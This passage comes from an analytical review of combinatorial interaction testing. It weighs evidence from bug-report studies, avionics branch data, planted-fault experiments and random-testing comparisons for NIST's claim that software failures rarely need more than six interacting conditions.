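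Kuhn and Reilly could not get a usable count of conditions from some reports. In both the Mozilla and Apache databases, some descriptions were too vague, and other reports turned out to concern user mistakes, such as an incorrect configuration. Some Apache reports only identified a web page that caused the failure when viewed. A developer could reproduce the failure by opening the page, but Kuhn and Reilly could not tell which features of the page were necessary to trigger it.

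Leaving such reports out could make a large difference if they tend to be more complicated than the others. In the medical device study, 106 of the 109 classifiable failures (97%) needed at most two conditions. If all 233 unclassifiable recalls had needed more than two, the true share would be 106 out of 342, or 31%. This assumption is extreme, and it gives the lowest share consistent with the data.

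Garvin and Cohen (2011), in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, examined hundreds of faults from two open-source systems and found 28 that seemed to require a combination of features. When they checked these against the source code, only three met their definition of a true interaction. Testers could have found the other 25 without interaction testing, although trying different configurations made those faults easier to expose.

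Garvin and Cohen asked what in the code caused the fault, whereas NIST counted the conditions in a description of the failure. Their result still bears on NIST's counts, because a report describes one way to trigger a fault and there may be a simpler way that nobody has reported. Suppose a report describes a crash with two features switched on, but a different input would cause the same crash with only one of them. A reader of the report would count two features, even though one is enough. For covering arrays, the relevant count is the smallest number of conditions that can trigger the fault, so a count from an accurate report can still be too high.

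### Studies that count something else

Two older studies in Kuhn and colleagues' comparison measured how many bugs particular tests found instead of counting the conditions needed for each failure. One covered the Remote Agent, software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. According to Kuhn and Reilly, tests of all single values and all pairs found 88% of the bugs that kept the planner from producing a correct plan, but only half of the bugs in its interface to the engine. The testers did not try larger combinations, so the missed bugs could have needed three or more conditions, or a value the tests had not included. The other study tested operating system functions on 15 commercial systems. Trying all single values triggered over 80% of the errors it detected.

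Studies of larger distributed systems usually count the events needed to trigger a failure. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Two people examined each failure independently, and the team reproduced 73 of them. An input event could be starting a service, writing to a file, changing the configuration or losing contact with a machine. One event was enough for 23% of the failures, two for 73%, three for 90% and four for 95%.

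These percentages resemble NIST's, but an event can involve several conditions. In one failure of HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of data on several machines, a user uploads a file while only one storage machine is running. The coordinating machine records that the data needs a second copy and that its version number is 100. The user then adds to the file, which changes the version on the storage machine to 101 but doesn't update the coordinator's record. When a second storage machine starts, the coordinator sends the first a request to copy version 100. The first machine rejects the request because it has version 101, so the data still has no second copy.

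Yuan and colleagues count three events here: the upload, the addition and the start of the second machine. Using NIST's method, one might count five conditions by including that only one storage machine was running at first and that the user added to the same data that was waiting for a copy. Neither count includes the order of the events, which the failure also depends on. Order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event, so an ordinary covering array would not be guaranteed to find those failures even if it contained every event as a parameter.

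They also counted how many machines it took to reproduce each failure. Three were enough in 98% of cases. One failure needed more than 1,024, because it occurred only when simultaneous connections to Redis, an in-memory database, exceeded a limit set by the operating system. NIST would probably count this as a single condition. A failure with a low FTFI number can therefore take many machines to reproduce.

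Researchers who study concurrency bugs, which depend on the relative timing of operations that run at the same time, count different units. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) examined 105 such bugs from four open-source applications. They could reliably trigger about 92% of them by forcing a particular order on at most four memory accesses, meaning individual reads or writes of data. This is also a small number, but a black-box tester cannot directly control memory accesses, so the same inputs may trigger the bug on one run and not on the next.

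Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, found a similar pattern in 200 bugs that developers fixed between 2019 and 2023 in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One or two threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time, were enough to trigger 98.5% of the bugs. However, 27.5% of the bugs appeared only when specific interrupts occurred, which are signals that make the processor stop what it is doing and respond to something else. In addition, 45% could not appear in the virtual machines that the kernel's main automated testing service uses, because they depended on hardware or configurations that those machines lacked. Counting threads leaves out these requirements, so the 98.5% cannot be compared with NIST's figure for two conditions.

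All three studies support the idea that testers can reproduce most failures with a few conditions. None provides an independent estimate of how many failures a covering array of a given strength would catch.

### Failures that need more than six conditions

NIST has not yet seen a failure that needs seven conditions, and says such failures appear to be extremely rare. By 2019, Kuhn and colleagues had plotted ten data sets, including one for the Chinese operating system NeoKylin. In all ten, every failure could be triggered by six or fewer conditions.

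The counts suggest that failures needing seven or more conditions are rare, but they don't show precisely how rare. Without Bell's data and the 666 reports, and with the lower figure for Apache, the table covers about 1,150 failures. If one failure in 390 needed seven or more conditions, a random sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate, about 15 of the 5,804 failures reported for the database HBase, in the records that Yuan and colleagues used, would be of this kind. Bug reports are also not a random sample of faults, because people report the failures they run into.

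In the study by Yuan and colleagues, 5% of failures, or about ten, needed more than four events, which is the closest thing to a counterexample in the field data. The category has no upper limit, so some of these failures could exceed six conditions by NIST's method, especially if a reader counted the particular file, machine or setting that each event required. They do not refute NIST's statement, because Yuan and colleagues counted events, but they make it less certain that the limit of six would hold in a careful recount of failures in distributed systems. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) also raises doubts, because it used faults planted by researchers and found higher degrees of interaction in train-control software than studies of failure reports suggest.

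Much larger collections of bugs now exist, but size alone does not show how many conditions it takes to trigger a fault. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 14,000 defects that developers had fixed before or after release. An automatic classifier sorted the defects by the labels and text of the reports and by who had filed them. The researchers also measured the complexity of the affected code and how often developers had changed it. They found that defects that escaped testing were concentrated in older, frequently changed code, but they did not count the conditions needed to trigger each one.

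## Why failures might involve few conditions

Most recorded failures needed few conditions, but we can't determine why from bug reports alone. Programmers may seldom write faults that need many conditions, or they may write many that go unreported because nobody triggers them. Six-way testing finds nearly all faults if those needing many conditions are rare, but it could miss many if they are common and hidden.

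### How many variables a branch uses

A program decides which statements to run at its branches, such as the `if` statements around the defective lines in the pressure and volume example. In an appendix to their guide, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures rarely need four or more conditions because branches rarely involve four or more variables. They tested this on data from aircraft software. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, had studied logical expressions from five airborne systems for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Of these 20,256 expressions, 7,685 controlled an `if` or `while` statement:

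| Variables in the branch | Branches | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,691 | 74.1% |
| 2 | 1,509 | 93.7% |
| 3 | 344 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 91 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 23 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 8 | 99.8% |
| 7 to 9 | 17 | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 100% |

Other software may have more complicated branches than the five systems, which all belonged to level A, the class for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers of level A software must show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. Under the standard form of that rule, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, which gives programmers a reason to keep decisions short.

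A branch can have more variables than the number of conditions needed to trigger a fault in the code it leads to. Chilenski often uses the example "A and (B or C)", which has three variables but is true whenever A and B are true, and false whenever A is false. A branch that joins 19 variables with "or" is taken if any one of them is true.

Nesting has the opposite effect. In the pressure and volume example, each `if` uses one variable, but the program reaches the defective lines only when both conditions hold. Suppose one avionics branch is nested inside another, with both drawn at random from the table and sharing no variables. The inner block then depends on more than four variables about 6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a single branch. Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering data, notes that a nested condition implicitly contains the decisions of the `if` statements around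 it, and the blogger therefore expected inner conditions to get shorter with depth. If so, counting variables one branch at a time understates the total most in deeply nested code.

A variable can also depend on several inputs. The branch `if (risk > 5)` uses one variable, but an earlier function may have computed the risk from a patient's age, weight and dose. Binkley and Harman (2003) measured how many of a function's inputs could affect its branch conditions, and could rule out only about 30% of them. However, they also found that functions with more inputs had lower levels of dependence. Many different input values may also lead the program to take the same branch. For example, many combinations of age, weight and dose might give a risk above 5.

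Branches therefore plausibly explain why the counts fall so steeply, but they don't limit how many conditions a failure can require, because nesting can always add another.

### Testing removes the easy faults first

The NASA failures have almost the same distribution as the avionics branches, with 68% needing one condition and 93% needing at most two. Kuhn and colleagues suspect this is because the NASA software was still in development. They think that untested code contains faults in roughly the proportions of its branches, and that testing and use then remove the easily triggered ones, so the remaining faults need more conditions on average. The guide contrasts the NASA system with "fielded software like all other types reported", but its table lists the Mozilla and Apache versions as development or beta releases. Faults in those two were much harder to trigger than those in the NASA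 system, so the stage of development can't be the whole explanation.

Kacker and Kuhn later turned the idea into a model. The model is based on one assumption about the distribution of branch conditions and another about the proportion of *t*-way combinations that testing has covered. It closely reproduces the recorded distributions. For any single value of *t*, it includes as a special case the standard exponential model of software reliability, in which each equal period of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining faults.

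A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 faults in the proportions of the avionics branches. Each parameter has ten equally likely values, each condition requires one of them, and developers fix a fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that needs *t* conditions then survives *N* random tests with probability (1 − 10⁻ᵗ)ᴺ. The last six columns give the percentage of remaining faults that need at most that many conditions:

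| Tests run | Faults left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 74 | 94 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 313 | 29 | 80 | 94 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 131 | 0 | 55 | 86 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 81 | 90 | 93 |

The row for 20 tests looks a lot like the Mozilla data, where the figures were 29, 76, 95, 97, 99 and 100. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the number of tests can be chosen to fit. The table also describes faults that nobody has found yet, while a bug database lists faults that somebody has found. Of the faults that the next 20 tests would uncover, 72% need one condition and 27% need two. Reported faults can therefore need few conditions even when the faults still in the program need more.

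This may partly explain why medical devices already in use had such simple faults. Kuhn and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on what they call the "Heisenbug" hypothesis, which holds that faults in finished products are transient and hard to reproduce.

A bigger problem with the expectation is that a single condition can be very rare. One medical device failed when its electrodes were old, and a tester with new electrodes could have run any number of tests without seeing that failure. No amount of flying Ariane 4 would have produced the horizontal velocity that led to the loss of Ariane 5. In the calculation above, every single condition has a probability of one in ten, so nearly all single-condition faults are removed within a few dozen tests. In real products, some of these faults last for years. New versions also add code, which can contain new easy faults.

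### Sparse effects in designed experiments

Statisticians see a similar pattern in farming and manufacturing experiments. When an experiment varies many factors, usually only a few have much influence on the result. This is called effect sparsity. Main effects, meaning the average change from altering one factor, also tend to be larger than interactions between two factors, which tend to be larger than interactions among three. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) measured such regularities across 113 data sets from published experiments.

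The interaction rule resembles patterns found in traditional experiments less than it seems to. Kuhn and colleagues note in their tutorial that a traditional experiment measures a continuous quantity, which interactions raise or lower, whereas a software test passes or fails, and interactions change the path through the program.

Suppose a program has three switches, A, B and C, and fails only when all three are on, which is one of the eight possible settings. With A on, a quarter of the settings fail, and with A off none do, so the main effect of A is 1/4. By the usual definitions, the main effects of B and C, the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction are also 1/4, so the interactions are as large as the main effects. Ignoring a small three-way interaction in a crop trial makes the predicted yield slightly wrong, but a tester who ignores the three-way interaction here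 can miss the failure completely.

A program's branches and data flow determine whether only a few of its inputs affect any one output. The analogy with effect sparsity makes it more plausible that only a few do, but the code is better evidence.

### Rare faults go unreported

Suppose every parameter has *v* values and users choose among them uniformly at random. A fault that needs particular values of *t* parameters then causes a failure with probability *v*⁻ᵗ in each run. With ten values per parameter, a six-condition fault causes a failure once in a million runs on average, and an eight-condition fault once in a hundred million.

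After a million runs, the chance that a fault has caused at least one failure is 63% if it needs six conditions, 10% if it needs seven and 1% if it needs eight. Faults that need five or fewer are almost certain to have caused one. If the program contained equal numbers of each kind, the reported faults would appear to stop at about six conditions. After ten times as many runs, they would appear to stop at about seven.

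The effect depends heavily on how many values each option can take. With on-off options, an eight-condition fault causes a failure once in 256 runs on average, so users should come across such faults quickly if they are common. But most people leave most settings at their defaults, so combinations of several unusual settings are much rarer than the formula implies.

Some evidence suggests that this bias is real. According to the guide by Kuhn and colleagues, developers often find that parts of a program that have worked for months fail when usage jumps, for example because new customers have records with odd combinations of values. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (2016), a MySQL study by Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, found that bugs of a type that is generally harder to reproduce involved more interacting factors. A developer who can't reproduce a bug is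 less likely to fix it or to record exactly what triggers it.

Detection bias can't explain the whole pattern, though. A single run of the earlier device, which has 20 inputs of ten values each, contains 20 single values, 190 pairs and 125,970 eight-way combinations. If every possible combination, of any size, were equally likely to be faulty, eight-way faults would cause over 6,000 times as many failures as one-way faults. Users don't see mostly complicated failures, so programmers must write far fewer complicated faults than an even spread would produce.

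Exhaustive testing avoids the bias because it tries every combination, however rare in use. NIST exhaustively tested how web browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, which have up to 15 parameters. Kuhn and colleagues report in their tutorial that the full set had 36,626 tests, and that 1,818 tests covering all 4-way combinations found all 72 failures, while 3-way tests found only 27. This is good evidence that the software had no complicated faults, at least for the values NIST chose, but it comes from one small and unusually well-specified area.

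### When rare faults matter

For much software, a fault that causes a failure only once in a hundred million runs does not matter. A laboratory that runs a program a thousand times a day would wait about 270 years for the failure. But a web service that handles 10,000 requests a second would reach it in under three hours. Rare faults can also add up, and 10,000 different such faults would together cause a failure about once in 10,000 runs.

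Attackers change the calculation too, because they look for the combinations that ordinary users don't try. Kuhn and colleagues make this point about network settings that cause a deadlock, in which the network stops because each part is waiting for another. They rate the risk of choosing such a setting by accident as low and the risk of an attacker finding one as much higher. (Their example isn't really a rare fault. They divide the 14 deadlocks they found by all 31 million possible settings, but more than one in a hundred of their random tests also deadlocked.)

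Finally, some failures are so severe that even a tiny probability is unacceptable. A fault that could crash an aircraft deserves attention even if it occurs so rarely that it would be harmless in a word processor.

### How much the absence of a seventh condition proves

Even if the 1,150 or so failures counted earlier were a random sample, they could not rule out that one failure in 390 needs seven or more conditions. NIST's four original studies alone give a looser limit. They classified up to about 800 failures, and the chance that a random sample of 800 contains no such failure, (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁰, falls to 5% when the true share *p* is about 0.4%.

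A limit of 0.4% is too high to show that failures never need more than six conditions. In the avionics data, 0.25% of branches used more than six variables. If failures followed the same distribution, 800 failures would include two such cases on average, with about a one in seven chance of including none. NIST's *Our Research Program* now refers to thousands of failure reports, and three thousand would lower the limit to 0.1%. But NIST's largest collection consists of denial-of-service vulnerabilities, nearly all of which need only one condition, so it is weak evidence about other software.

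The reports are also not a random sample. They come from a few programs, and failures in the same program share developers and reporting habits. The Mozilla sample included only bugs that developers had fixed. In the medical device study, more than two-thirds of the recalls had too little detail to classify.

Even a random sample of reports would only limit the share of *reported* failures that involve seven or more conditions. Suppose a fault with that many conditions is a hundred times less likely to reach a bug database than a simpler one, roughly as in the million-run example for eight conditions. Then such faults could account for at most 0.4% of reports and still make up as much as 27% of all faults in the software. The true share is probably much lower, given the evidence from branches and the browser tests, but the reports alone can't rule out a share that high.

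A fault can take more than six conditions to trigger. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2014), in *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, describe a test program with seeded faults that take up to nine.

The steep decline after the first few conditions seems to be a property of the code people write. It may be less steep in some fields, since *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* found that 4-way tests of train-control software missed 40% of the planted faults on average. The number six, however, mostly reflects what people have examined. It depends on a handful of Apache and Mozilla reports, and on how long users ran those programs before someone counted the reports.

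## Experiments with known faults

To measure what share of a program's faults a set of tests would miss, researchers need a program whose faults they already know. Failure reports aren't enough because they omit faults that nobody triggered. Researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many each test set exposes. If the program has few enough settings, they can instead run every combination and record all the ones that fail.

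### The collision-avoidance module

Kuhn and Okun ran their TCAS arrays on 41 faulty versions of the module, which takes 12 inputs describing two aircraft and works out whether to advise the pilot to climb, to descend or neither. Other researchers had planted the faults by hand. About two-thirds of the versions had one small change, such as a different constant, `>` in place of `>=` or a missing condition, and the rest had several changes or more complex ones. A formal model of the module served as the oracle. Two versions were duplicates and one error had no effect once compiled, which left 38 versions.

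Epifanovskaya, Meeson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Input Generation for More Effective Software Testing*, repeated the experiment with the same input values and 28 faulty versions of their own, each with a single change. The table gives the number of versions that each test set exposed:

| Strength | Kuhn and Okun (38 versions) | Epifanovskaya and colleagues (28 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 (53%) | 4 (14%) |
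| 3 | 28 (74%) | 16 (57%) |
| 4 | 34 (89%) | 21 (75%) |
| 5 | 36 (95%) | 27 (96%) |
| 6 | 37 (97%) | 27 (96%) |

Kuhn and Okun report a 100% detection rate for strength 5, but this counts every version exposed by any test set of strength 5 or lower. The six-way tests alone missed one version that a smaller set had caught. A complete six-way array can't miss a fault that needs six or fewer conditions on the chosen values. So unless the six-way tests left out some combination, that fault needs at least seven conditions, and one of the smaller sets caught it by luck. Kuhn and Okun don't draw this conclusion, but they note that their tool filled in unspecified inputs differently at each strength, which could explain the lucky catch.

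Pairwise tests detected 53% of the faults in one experiment and 14% in the other, although both used the same program and input values. Part of the difference must come from the faults, since the two groups used different ones, but the tests also differed. The module should give no advisory for most inputs. Of the 100 pairwise tests in the repeat experiment, 95 produced no advisory, five produced an advisory to climb and none produced one to descend. Such a set has little chance of exposing a fault in the code that chooses between climbing and descending. Kuhn and Okun's tool reduced this problem by using the formal model to choose values for the inputs that a combination left free. It looked for values that would produce each possible output, which turned 100 combinations into 156 tests. Their higher detection rate may therefore be partly due to having a model of what the module should do.

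Higher strength required many more tests in both experiments. Kuhn and Okun ran about 8 tests for each faulty version they detected at strength 2 and about 300 at strength 6. Detection rose more slowly with strength than failure reports would suggest, so they inferred that the planted errors were relatively hard to detect.

In the repeat experiment, one faulty version escaped every covering array because of the values chosen for the tests, not the strength of the arrays. The correct module compares the vertical separation of the aircraft with 600, while the faulty one compares it with 500. Only a value from 501 to 600 can expose the fault, and the tests used separations of 299, 300 and 601. When Epifanovskaya and colleagues drew values at random from each range instead of fixing one in advance, a six-way array of 3,837 tests exposed all 28 versions.

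They also found that chance affects how many faults a single array exposes. Three four-way arrays with randomly drawn values exposed 17, 23 and 25 faulty versions. The arrays differed in the order in which the generator received the ranges. A difference of a few faults between two strengths in one run may therefore mean little.

Building tests around a well-chosen input helped as much as raising the strength of the array. Epifanovskaya and colleagues started from a rare input that made the module advise a descent, and changed exactly three of its values at a time in every possible way. These 2,988 tests exposed 27 faulty versions, as many as the 3,607 tests of the five-way array.

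### Bugs in a spacecraft planner

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) covers real bugs in NASA's Remote Agent planner. The planner had 20 test parameters, including the plan's start time, the camera's state and the time the spacecraft needed to turn. The testers ran 126 tests that covered all pairs of the chosen values. Because a failed pairwise test was often hard to diagnose, they added 119 tests that each changed one parameter of a scenario known to work. Other bugs were found through 22 interface tests or by chance during development.

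| Kind of bug | Found by single-value tests | Added by pairwise tests | Found only in other ways | Share found by the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |

The top two rows together give the 88% that Kuhn and Reilly quoted. The original lists interface and engine bugs separately ("engine" apparently means the planner's search software), and the tests found about half of each. Across all four groups, the tests found 129 of 193 bugs, or 67%.

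These are shares of the known bugs. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can know the true total, and any bug still in the planner would lower the percentages. In this respect the study is closer to a collection of failure reports than to an experiment with planted faults, but it also records which tests found which bugs.

Some of the misses had little to do with strength. One bug depended on how three times compared with one another: how long the ion engine took to start, how long remained until the next navigation images, and how long the turn to the first asteroid lasted. The pairwise tests missed it, as expected for a three-parameter bug, but a three-way array of the same values could have missed it too, because the testers had chosen values mostly by intuition. Smith and colleagues say that an equation relating the times would have identified the values worth testing.

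The original tests included ten start times. Shortly before the flight, the team used its knowledge of the planner to identify 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change. It ran 88 tests at, near and between those times and found two new bugs. The planner made no errors during the flight experiment.

### Why higher strength helped little in train control

The least favourable result comes from *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, which used 37 programs, with ten inputs on average, from a train-control system made by Bombardier Transportation in Sweden. The researchers made 1,368 faulty copies, known as mutants, each with one small automatic change that could swap a logical, comparison, arithmetic or timer block for another, negate a connection or alter a constant. The average share of mutants detected rose only from 52% with pairwise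 testing to 57% with three-way testing and 61% with four-way testing, although the average number of tests per program rose from 20 for pairwise to 106 for four-way.

The researchers found none of these differences statistically significant. That result is weak evidence that strength made no difference, because they used a test for independent samples even though the same 37 programs appeared at every strength. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% across programs, and in such a test that much variation can hide a modest but consistent gain within each program.

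The 39% of mutants that four-way testing missed are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that faults may involve more conditions than earlier work had found, but they did not count the conditions for the missed mutants, and the detection rates make this explanation doubtful. Moving from two-way to three-way testing raised detection by five percentage points, and moving to four-way testing raised it by another four. If the missed mutants all needed five to ten conditions, each of those six levels would have to account for an average of 6.5% of all mutants. Faults would then become rarer from two conditions to four and common again above four.

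Several other causes could keep a mutant hidden at any strength:

- *Memory and time.* The programs run in a continuous loop, and some contain timers or blocks that remember earlier inputs. A mutant might replace a timer that delays switching on with one that delays switching off. To see the difference, a tester has to change an input and wait long enough, and a row of input values doesn't specify either step.
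- *The chosen values.* A mutant that changes a constant from 5 to 6 may behave differently for only a narrow range of inputs, as with the altitude threshold in TCAS.
- *Harmless changes.* Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. The researchers couldn't tell which ones these were and counted them all as missed.

If these causes together made 35% of the mutants undetectable by any covering array, then pairwise tests found 80% of the rest, three-way tests 88% and four-way tests 94%. Those rates would be much like the ones in the failure reports. The 35% figure is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that the results are compatible with the interaction rule.

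The results don't confirm the rule either. Kuhn and colleagues had limited their argument for testing all combinations to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Programs with timers and memory may fall outside that limit, and a tester can see this before running anything. Excluding them protects the rule, but it also means the rule doesn't cover a great deal of safety-critical control software, which has timers and memory too.

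### Every configuration of one program

JHipster generates web applications from the user's choice of database, login method, build tool and other options. In *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues generated and tested an application for each of the 26,256 valid configurations in their model of JHipster 3.6.1. Two people spent four months building the test system, and the tests then ran on 80 machines for four nights.

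Of all the configurations, 9,376 (36%) failed to compile or build. Six faults accounted for 9,134 of these failures, and Halin and colleagues attributed the other 242 to their own testing tools and network. Five of the six faults needed two conditions. For example, applications that combined the MongoDB database with social login didn't compile, because a template lacked one line of code. The sixth fault needed four conditions: the MariaDB database, a single-piece application, no search engine, and packaging with the tool Docker.

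With all the faults known, Halin and colleagues could check what covering arrays would have found, and compare them with random samples of the same size:

| Strength | Configurations | Faults found | Average for random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 41 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 126 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 374 | 6 | 5.6 |

The three-way array found the four-condition fault by chance, but this was likely because the fault affected 5.6% of all configurations. A random sample of 41 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The MongoDB fault needed only two conditions but affected just 0.5% of configurations, so a random sample of 41 would miss it about 80% of the time. The number of conditions is a poor guide to how often a fault shows up when options have different numbers of values and constraints rule out many combinations. A pairwise array is certain to include a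 configuration with both MongoDB and social login, however few such configurations there are.

JHipster's developers had been testing 12 popular configurations after each change, and none of them failed. A random choice of 12 would have had about a one in 200 chance of including no failures. The developers had presumably already fixed the faults in the popular configurations, which would fit the idea that testing removes the faults it can easily find.

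Like NIST's exhaustive browser tests, this experiment didn't depend on users stumbling on a combination, so it can be used to check failure reports. Halin and colleagues found that JHipster's own issue tracker already covered the six important faults, and they conclude that a tracker can approximate the full list well. However, even the rarest of the six affected about one configuration in 200, so the agreement doesn't show whether a tracker would also cover faults that appear once in a million.

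Running every configuration can also still miss faults. The tests run on each generated application were mostly standard and used a small set of sample data. On average, they ran 45% of the lines of Java and 32% of the JavaScript, and they could have missed a fault that needed a particular option together with unusual data. Over a third of the configurations failed, and a configuration that fails to build can't reveal a second fault that would appear later.

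### Other ways to choose configurations

In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) compared covering arrays of strength 2 to 6 with simpler methods of sampling configurations, using 135 known configuration faults from 24 open-source C programs. According to Halin and colleagues' summary, pairwise sampling did well, but so did a method that tests just two configurations, one with as many options as possible switched on and one with as many as possible switched off.

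On JHipster, the two-configuration method found an average of only 0.67 of the six faults, probably because many of JHipster's options are mutually exclusive. A C program can often include most of its optional code at once, but a JHipster application can't use both MongoDB and MariaDB as its main database. Halin and colleagues also tried the first pair of configurations their solver produced, as Medeiros and colleagues had done, and found no faults.

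Results also depend on whether researchers count faults or failures. Halin and colleagues tested all 574 JHipster configurations that had either as many options as possible turned on or as many as possible turned off. Of these, 190 failed, because of two faults. A pairwise sample of 41 configurations had 14 failures, which came from five faults.

The preferred strength also varies between studies. Halin and colleagues cite work by Apel and others on six configurable systems, where three-way sampling was the best compromise between running time and faults found. They also cite a study of 43 configuration bugs in Linux, in which 22 bugs needed two options and the next most common number of options was three. For JHipster, they prefer pairwise sampling, which found five faults with a third as many configurations as the three-way array.

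Newer generators are mostly designed to produce small arrays, and Krupke and colleagues list more than a dozen algorithms whose main aim is full coverage with a small sample. A smaller array still covers every combination up to its strength, but it includes fewer of the larger combinations by chance. Chance coverage of this kind exposed JHipster's four-condition fault at strength 3. Two arrays of the same strength but different sizes may therefore find different numbers of faults, which a comparison of sizes alone doesn't show.

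In *Code-Aware Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Ahmed, Gargantini and colleagues (2019) varied each input, measured how much the share of code that ran changed, and used higher strength for the inputs with the largest effect. On five programs with planted faults, this exposed faults that testing all inputs at equal strength had missed. They did not consider the effort of running the tests, so some of the gain may come from having more tests.

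### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

The train-control researchers justify their use of mutants with earlier evidence that test sets which detect most mutants are also good at detecting real faults. If so, mutants are a reasonable way to rank test sets. But a mutant may not need as many conditions as a real fault does, and the percentages for each strength depend on how many conditions are needed.

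There is reason to expect mutants and real faults to differ in how many conditions it takes to trigger them. The train-control researchers applied each type of change wherever possible, so their mutants are spread across the code. Since nesting adds conditions, the number required to trigger a mutant depends heavily on how the program is built, and much less on which mistakes programmers tend to make or which ones earlier testing has already removed.

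At least four of the six JHipster faults came from something missing: a line of code, a dependency, a condition in a template, and a packaged copy of a login server. The train-control mutants, by contrast, only altered or replaced existing parts. Some of the TCAS versions had a condition removed, which is closer to the JHipster faults.

Smith and colleagues suggested planting faults in the proportions testers expect in the real system. This would make the results easier to apply, but the tester would first need to know how many real faults require two conditions to trigger, how many require three, and so on, which is what the experiments are supposed to measure.

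Pairwise tests found from 14% of the faults (in the second TCAS experiment) to 83% (in JHipster), so neither figure is a sound forecast for another program. A tester who instead raises the strength until no new faults appear can still miss faults. In the second TCAS experiment, a tester following that rule would have stopped after the six-way array, whose 11,018 tests exposed no more versions than the five-way array had. The tester would have missed the fault in the altitude threshold, which one well-chosen value could have exposed.

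## Comparisons with random testing

Any reasonably large set of tests finds some faults, so a covering array is worth building only if it finds more than tests chosen without one. Random testing is the natural comparison because it needs no theory of faults. The tester picks a random value for each parameter, runs the test and repeats until time runs out. On JHipster, a pairwise array of 41 configurations found five of the six faults, while random samples of the same size found 4.5 on average. Kuhn and Kacker note that random testing sometimes does surprisingly well, partly because any random set of tests achieves some coverage under any criterion.

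Comparisons of combinatorial and random testing usually use the same input model and the same oracle for both methods, so the results show only what careful arrangement of the tests adds.

### What random tests cover by chance

As in the earlier bound on array size, *N* random tests all miss a given *t*-way combination with probability (1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)ᴺ if each parameter has *v* equally likely values. On average, they therefore cover this share of the combinations:

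1 − (1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)ᴺ

For the ten font options, 13 well-chosen tests cover all 960 combinations of three settings. Thirteen random tests cover 1 − (7/8)¹³, or about 82%, and miss about 170. For the device with 20 inputs of ten values each, a 180-test array covers every pair of values, while 180 random tests cover 84% of them.

The share of combinations covered is also the chance of triggering a fault that needs one particular combination. For the font options, the chances in percent are:

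| Conditions the fault needs | 13 random tests | 13-test array of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 82 | 100 |
| 4 | 57 | at most 81 |
| 5 | 34 | at most 41 |
| 6 | 19 | at most 20 |

The limits in the last three rows apply to any 13 tests. For example, four options have 16 possible combinations of settings, and 13 tests can include at most 13 of them. The array has a clear advantage for faults that need three conditions, where random tests miss about one in six. With fewer conditions, random tests also find nearly all the faults. With five or six, neither method can do much better than the other.

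The array's advantage over random testing also has a general limit. An array of strength *t* needs at least *v*ᵗ tests, and *v*ᵗ random tests cover at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the *t*-way combinations. So if there are no constraints and all values are equally likely, a random set as large as the array has at least a 63% chance of finding any single fault that the array is certain to find.

In practice the gap is usually smaller, because most arrays are larger than the minimum and the random set gets the extra tests too. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, generated arrays for 20 combinations of parameters and values, and measured how much random sets of the same size covered. These are four of their results, in percent:

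| Input model | Pairs | Triples | 4-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters, 2 values | 94.1 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| 10 parameters, 10 values | 82.1 | 90.6 | 94.6 |
| 25 parameters, 2 values | 95.9 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 25 parameters, 10 values | 90.0 | 97.8 | 99.6 |

The figure for triples in the first row is 94% rather than 82% because the generator needed 20 tests for ten two-valued parameters, although the same paper prints the 13-test array. A poor generator can therefore make random testing look better in a comparison.

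Covering the last few combinations at random takes many tests. Kuhn and colleagues needed 61 random tests, on average, to cover every triple in the first row, and 191,910 to cover every 4-way combination in the last row, where the covering array had 54,856 tests. Across all 20 models, random testing needed 3.9 times as many tests as the covering array to cover all pairs, 3.8 times as many for triples and 3.2 times as many for 4-way combinations.

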